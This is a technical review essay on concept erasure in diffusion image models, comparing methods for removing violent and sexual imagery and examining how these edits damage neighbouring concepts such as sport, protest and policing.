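Violence can take visually different forms, such as bloodshed, gunfights and riots. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows examples in which two existing methods, SAFREE and TRCE, remove the bloodshed but leave the gunfights and riots.

They argue that such methods fail because they represent a broad concept with a single signal. Their own method uses 16 signals. For each harmful concept, they generated 400 prompts, paired each with a version that keeps the setting but leaves out the harm, and made four pictures from every prompt. CLIP's image encoder turned each picture into a vector. Within each pair of prompts, they subtracted each of the four harmless vectors from each of the four harmful ones, which gave 16 differences. A clustering algorithm then sorted the differences from all the pairs into 16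 groups. They call the centre of each group a prototype.

Cai and colleagues then trained a text embedding to match each prototype. During generation, the method finds the prototype p closest to the user's prompt c. If the two are similar enough, it steers the picture away from p:

ε̃ = ε_θ(xₜ) + α · [ε_θ(xₜ, c) − ε_θ(xₜ)] − β · [ε_θ(xₜ, p) − ε_θ(xₜ)]

The first two terms are ordinary guidance with scale α, and β sets the strength of the erasure.

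They tested the method on I2P, a collection of 4,703 user prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. The table shows how often a detector called Q16 flagged pictures from the violence prompts. For this test, the method used the prototypes for all seven of I2P's harmful categories at once.

| Method | Pictures flagged (%) |
|---|---|
| Original | 40.1 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 19.7 |
| RECE | 14.2 |
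| AdaVD | 12.7 |
| SAFREE | 9.6 |
| ESD | 6.3 |
| TRCE | 6.2 |
| Prototypes | 5.8 |

The prototypes did best, but ESD, which uses one target prompt and no prototypes, was only half a percentage point behind. The comparison is loose because Cai and colleagues took ESD's figure from an earlier paper. These results give little support to the idea that violence needs many separate signals. Cai and colleagues varied the number of prototypes for sexual and shocking content, but not for violence. Q16 flags anything inappropriate, so a low rate does not show which kinds of violence a method removed.

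The prototypes themselves come closer to testing Han and colleagues' claim. To interpret each one, Cai and colleagues found the words in CLIP's vocabulary with the most similar vectors. Of the 12 violence prototypes they describe, only one mainly matches words for blood and injury, such as "bloody" and "slaughter". Others match "protester" and "riots", "policeman" and "civilian", or "stadiums", "cheerleader" and "kickoff", and one matches "bartender" and "waitress".

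So the difference between violent and harmless pictures in CLIP's embedding space includes much that isn't violent. Part of this may come from the method. Only four of the 16 differences for each pair of prompts compare pictures with the same random seed, so the others also contain accidental changes of scene. The matches are also weak, with cosine similarities below 0.2, and they describe CLIP's embedding space, which may differ from the denoising network's.

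Still, the method steers away from these directions. Depending on the similarity threshold, a prompt for a peaceful march could match the protest prototype, and a prompt for a football game could match the stadium prototype. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the model could still draw protests, police officers or contact sports.

The same problem appears with other harms. Five of the 16 prototypes for "illegal activity" are about graffiti or street art. One prototype for "shocking" matches "nigerians" and "blackhistorymonth", which suggests that a method can pick up prejudices from the training data and then suppress images of the people they target.

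### Replacing a fight with a conversation

In *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Kil, Nam and colleagues (2026) divide violence by hand, instead of by clustering, into four families: blood and gore, weapon attacks, physical combat and dramatic distress. Each family pairs harmful phrases with safe substitutes, such as "knife attack" with "handshake" and "brutal fight" with "friendly chat". A language model drafted these lists, and the researchers edited them lightly.

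The method first determines when to act by comparing, at each step, how the user's prompt and a general description of violence each change the noise prediction. Once the cosine similarity between the two changes exceeds a threshold, the method stays active for the remaining steps.

It then decides where to act, using attention maps for each family's words and example pictures. Every region of the image goes to the family with the highest score there. Finally, it adds this correction to the guided noise prediction:

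s · Σ M_f · [ε_θ(xₜ, safe_f) − ε_θ(xₜ, harm_f)]

The sum runs over the families f, M_f is the map for family f, and s sets the strength. In a region assigned to weapon attacks, the correction pushes away from attacks and towards handshakes.

Assigning each region to one family creates a sharp boundary between harms that often occur together. If a bloody knife scores 0.60 for blood and 0.55 for weapons, the method applies only the blood correction to that region. It computes new maps at every step, so a small change in the scores could assign the same region to the other family.

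Kil and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion v1.4 with 60 of I2P's violence prompts, chosen for their high toxicity scores. A vision-language model labelled each picture as safe, partially violent, fully violent or not relevant (if it had lost its meaningful content). Fully violent pictures fell from 37 (61.7 percent) to three (5.0 percent). The vision-language model's labels matched human ones on 90 percent of 40 pictures in the violence category.

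This is a large effect, though the headline safety rate of 88.3 percent counts partially violent pictures as successes. The remaining 6.7 percent, four pictures, were no longer relevant. UCE did not change the proportion of fully violent pictures, which stayed at 61.7 percent. This may be because UCE edits the model's response to particular words, and many I2P prompts do not name the harm they produce.

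The experiment gives only slight support to dividing violence into families. When Kil and colleagues averaged the four families into one signal, the safety rate was still 85.0 percent, a difference of two pictures out of 60. Division helped more with self-harm, raising the safety rate from 46.7 to 58.3 percent. For violence, removing the example pictures had a larger effect than averaging the families, lowering the safety rate to 71.7 percent.

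The method's main tests measure how much violence remains, but not how well neighbouring concepts survive. The words that activate the method include "weapon" and "fight", and it replaces physical combat with a conversation. A prompt for a boxing match could plausibly activate it and produce an image of two boxers talking.

### Features for blood and injury

A narrower edit might avoid this. Jiang and colleagues, whose method PEAK uses a sparse autoencoder to choose what to suppress, also looked for features related to violence. The features they selected were active on blood and injured body parts at denoising steps 5, 10 and 20. Suppressing them during generation weakened or removed the blood but left the people and the scene's layout largely unchanged.

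The evidence consists of example pictures, without success rates. It supports a causal role for the features, because the blood disappeared when the researchers changed them. But a picture of two men fighting without blood still shows a fight, so someone who wanted to erase violence might not accept it.

Jiang and colleagues tested the same kind of intervention on nudity. They switched off three groups of features and counted what a nudity detector found.

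| Features switched off | Armpits | Belly | Breasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115 | 132 | 283 |
| Armpit features | 21 | 90 | 194 |
| Belly feature | 102 | 37 | 250 |
| Breast features | 38 | 52 | 7 |

They conclude that each group controls a specific attribute. Each group did have its largest effect on its own body part, but the breast features also removed about two-thirds of the armpits and 60 percent of the bellies. The features may overlap, or the model may draw a shirt once it stops drawing breasts, which would also cover the armpits and belly. Blood and injury could be linked to fighting in either way, so the features' location in the picture doesn't show how selective the edit is.

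### Distances between related words

Another way to look for neighbours is to compare the noise predictions for different words before any edit. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, did this for "nudity" and four related words. For words a and b, the distance is

d(a, b) = ‖ε_θ(x_T, a) − ε_θ(x_T, b)‖²

where x_T is the pure noise at the start of generation. In the unedited model, "naked" was close to "nudity", while "sexual", "erotic" and "impure" were much further away.

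They then erased "nudity" with ESD and compared each word's new prediction with the original ones. The predictions for "nudity" and its close neighbour "naked" changed a lot, while those for the three distant words changed little, as we would expect if the distances in the unedited model reflected shared machinery.

Here the erasure did not spread far enough. All five words were supposed to lose their connection with nudity, but the edited model still produced nudity for 20 percent of a set of ordinary prompts, and for 76 percent after an attack that optimises the prompt. Li and colleagues reduced these figures to 6 and 26 percent by giving ESD a different target, which they optimised to lie near the centre of the group of words.

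Five words are a small sample, and "impure" has many meanings unrelated to nudity. The choice of step is a bigger limitation. At x_T, the input is almost entirely noise, so the best prediction is close to the input itself whatever the prompt. Two words that are close at that step could separate later. A more complete test would repeat the measurement throughout generation, and it could also use "violence", "conflict", "action" and "intensity". It needs no erasure, so it would be an easy first check on Han and colleagues' example.

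### Filtering violent pictures before training

A developer can also try to keep a concept out of the model from the start. OpenAI (2022), in *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations*, described using classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the training data of DALL·E 2, an early image generator. It set the filters to remove too much rather than too little, reasoning that it is easier to teach a model something later than to make it forget.

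The filters also made women less common in the remaining data. The word "woman" became 14 percent less frequent in the captions, compared with 6 percent for "man". OpenAI suggested this may be because the original data contained more sexualised images of women and because the classifiers were biased. It then gave the remaining images different weights in training to offset the change.

The side effect came from the choice of pictures to remove, not from shared weights in an image generator, because this was filtering rather than erasure. The filters did not target women, but they removed some harmless or borderline pictures of them along with the explicit ones. The published figures cover both filters together and do not show what the violence filter removed on its own. A violence filter could similarly remove news photographs, martial arts or historical paintings of battles, and a model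 trained on the remaining pictures would be worse at drawing such images even if its internal representations were perfectly separate.

### Where to cut between two concepts

Diffusion models imply decision boundaries, so Han and colleagues contrast them too sharply with classifiers, which they describe as having discrete boundaries. If a diffusion model can estimate how likely a picture is under "street fight" and under "boxing match", Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label, and the boundary lies where the two probabilities are equal. ESD's formula relies on a probability of this kind. But even a well-placed boundary doesn't determine what an eraser should do.

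Suppose a single number describes each picture. For pictures of the target, this number follows a Gaussian distribution centred at 0. For pictures of the neighbour, it follows one centred at 2. Both distributions have variance 1. If the two kinds of picture are equally common, the best classifier has its boundary at 1. The simplest eraser deletes every picture whose number is below a chosen cut.

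| Cut | Target left (%) | Neighbour removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 2.3 |
| 1 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 50.0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 84.1 |

Cutting at the classifier's boundary leaves 15.9 percent of the target and removes 15.9 percent of the neighbour. Moving the cut to 2 leaves only 2.3 percent of the target, but half of the neighbour disappears. (Noise brings the two centres closer together, which makes every cut worse.)

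The best place to cut depends on the cost of each mistake. If leaving one target picture is λ times as bad as losing one neighbour picture, the total cost is lowest at

cut = 1 + ½ ln λ

The classifier's boundary is the best place to cut only when λ = 1. A cut at 2 is best when λ is about 7.4. The best cut depends in the same way on how often people request each concept. If they request the neighbour 7.4 times as often as the target and both mistakes are equally bad, the best cut is at 0, which leaves half of the target. The pictures alone cannot determine λ or how often people request each concept.

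Deleting finished pictures is also the easiest case, because the remaining pictures are unchanged. Erasing a concept by changing the model's weights can change pictures on both sides of the boundary, because the same weights produce them all.

A classifier can ignore everything that two concepts have in common, but an eraser may have to change it. Suppose we describe each picture with two numbers, one for how strongly people are struggling with each other and one for the amount of blood. A typical street fight is (10, 2) and a boxing match is (10, 0). A classifier can separate them by checking whether the second number is above 1. An edit that only moves street fights across that boundary removes the blood and leaves the fight, much as in Jiang and colleagues' pictures. Removing the fight itself means lowering the first number, and boxing matches need a high first number just as much as street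 fights do.

A boundary also doesn't specify what to draw in place of the target. With η = 1 and the two Gaussians above, ESD's formula, P(x)/P(c|x)^η, gives a mixture of three Gaussians centred at 0, 2 and 4, in the proportions 1 : 2 : e⁴. About 95 percent of the pictures come from the Gaussian centred at 4, which is as far beyond the neighbour as the neighbour is from the target. Almost half of all pictures now lie above 4, compared with about 1 percent in the original model.

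A classifier with its boundary at 1 would put 98 percent of these pictures on the neighbour's side, so the erasure would score well even though most are typical of neither concept. Real edited models probably don't go this far, because ESD stops training early and matches noise predictions only approximately.

In PEAK, identifying the features that distinguish nudity was also not enough to remove it without damaging ordinary images. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model only to suppress those features, without the term that preserves the others, nudity detections fell from 582 to 0, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions dropped from 26.6 to 16.6 and FID reached 184.9. With the preservation term, there were six detections, the CLIP score was 26.5 and FID was 41.6.

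### How explicit boundaries can still help

A boundary can still improve an erasure even if it doesn't fully specify one. A method can use a threshold to determine when to leave a picture alone. When Kil and colleagues removed the threshold and applied their correction at every step, the safety rate for violence fell from 88.3 to 78.3 percent. The CLIP score, which measures how well pictures match their prompts, also dropped from 0.255 to 0.240 across all the harmful categories.

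In the 2026 revision of *SELECT*, first released in 2025, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues argue that the choice of anchor concept also determines how far the damage spreads. They say a method should therefore explicitly specify both the concept the target is mapped to and the concepts that must stay unchanged.

They first tested how much the choice of anchor matters for 300 concepts. They copied one cross-attention layer at a time from an erased model into the original and recorded how much the target weakened. If pᵤ is layer u's share of the total effect and N is the number of layers, the spread of the effect is

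D = exp(−Σ pᵤ ln pᵤ) / N

With 16 layers, D is 1 if they all contribute equally and 1/16 if one layer accounts for the whole effect. The effect was concentrated for celebrities and more spread out for objects and artistic styles. Concepts with a more dispersed effect tended to be harder to erase and to fail with more anchors. In one comparison, "dog" was more dispersed than "corgi". If this is because "dog" is a broader concept, "violence" should be more dispersed still. However, the link between dispersion and difficulty of erasure is a correlation, and D reflects where a particular edit acts as well as where the concept is.

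In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the erasure method fixed and changed only the type of anchor for ten targets. Erasure damaged closely related concepts much more than random ones. Anchors that overlapped with the target did little damage but erased it poorly. Unrelated anchors erased it more strongly but did the most damage, both to close neighbours and to other concepts. This is good evidence that the choice of anchor matters.

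The best compromise was a sibling, a concept from the same general category whose defining attributes exclude the target's. SELECT uses a language model to generate candidates and discards those that share too many associations with the target. It then uses the candidate that fits most naturally into the target's prompts as the anchor and adds the next best ones to the retain set.

Zhang and colleagues combined SELECT with SPEED, a closed-form erasure method, and compared it with two fixed anchors. The table gives averages over nine targets, including cat, banana and Spider-Man.

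| Anchor | Target left (%) | Synonyms left (%) | Neighbours kept (%) | Random concepts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 45.9 | 49.5 | 91.4 | 94.6 |
| General word | 35.6 | 44.1 | 91.6 | 94.6 |
| SELECT | 0.5 | 7.6 | 92.5 | 97.0 |

SELECT removed far more of the target without losing more neighbours, so the fixed anchors were a poor choice for this method. But the comparison changes both the anchor and the retain set, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A language model proposed both the retained siblings and the neighbours in the test, so the two lists may overlap.

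The benefit was less consistent for celebrities. With SPEED, SELECT reduced recognition of the erased celebrities from 24.2 to 12.7 percent and lowered recognition of the others by only 0.6 points. With MACE, it erased slightly more but preserved less, and the combined score fell from 87.3 to 86.3.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues that concerns violence more directly, a prompt with words such as "red", "wound" and "stain" could still produce bloodstains after they erased "blood". SELECT is designed to prevent this by measuring how strongly a candidate anchor predicts the words associated with the target. It uses a language model to estimate the average probability of those words given the anchor, then divides it by their average probability given the target. An anchor with a ratio of 0.1 evokes "wound" and "stain" a tenth as strongly as "blood" does. In the paper's examples, anchors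 with lower ratios left fewer traces of blood.

This approach suits blood better than violence as a whole. Blood belongs to a fairly clear category, and other liquids can replace it. The obvious siblings of violence are protest, sport and policing, but these can all include violence. A protest can be a riot, for example, and some sports consist of people hitting each other. These siblings therefore fail SELECT's requirement for an anchor, even though they most need protection.

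Han and colleagues also rely on a boundary, despite contrasting diffusion models with classifiers. Their formal definition of erasure begins with a yes-or-no test on the prompt t:

- If the meaning of t does not include the target, the new model must produce exactly what the old one did.
- If it does, the new model must produce what the old one would have drawn from an edited prompt, θ(t), with the target removed.

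The first rule fully protects any prompt that clearly has nothing to do with violence. For "two boxers in a ring", the outcome depends on whether the test classifies the prompt as violent. If it doesn't, the old model draws the match as before, including any blood. If it does, the definition requires θ to remove the violence and keep everything else, but doesn't specify whether the punches count as violence or as part of the sport.
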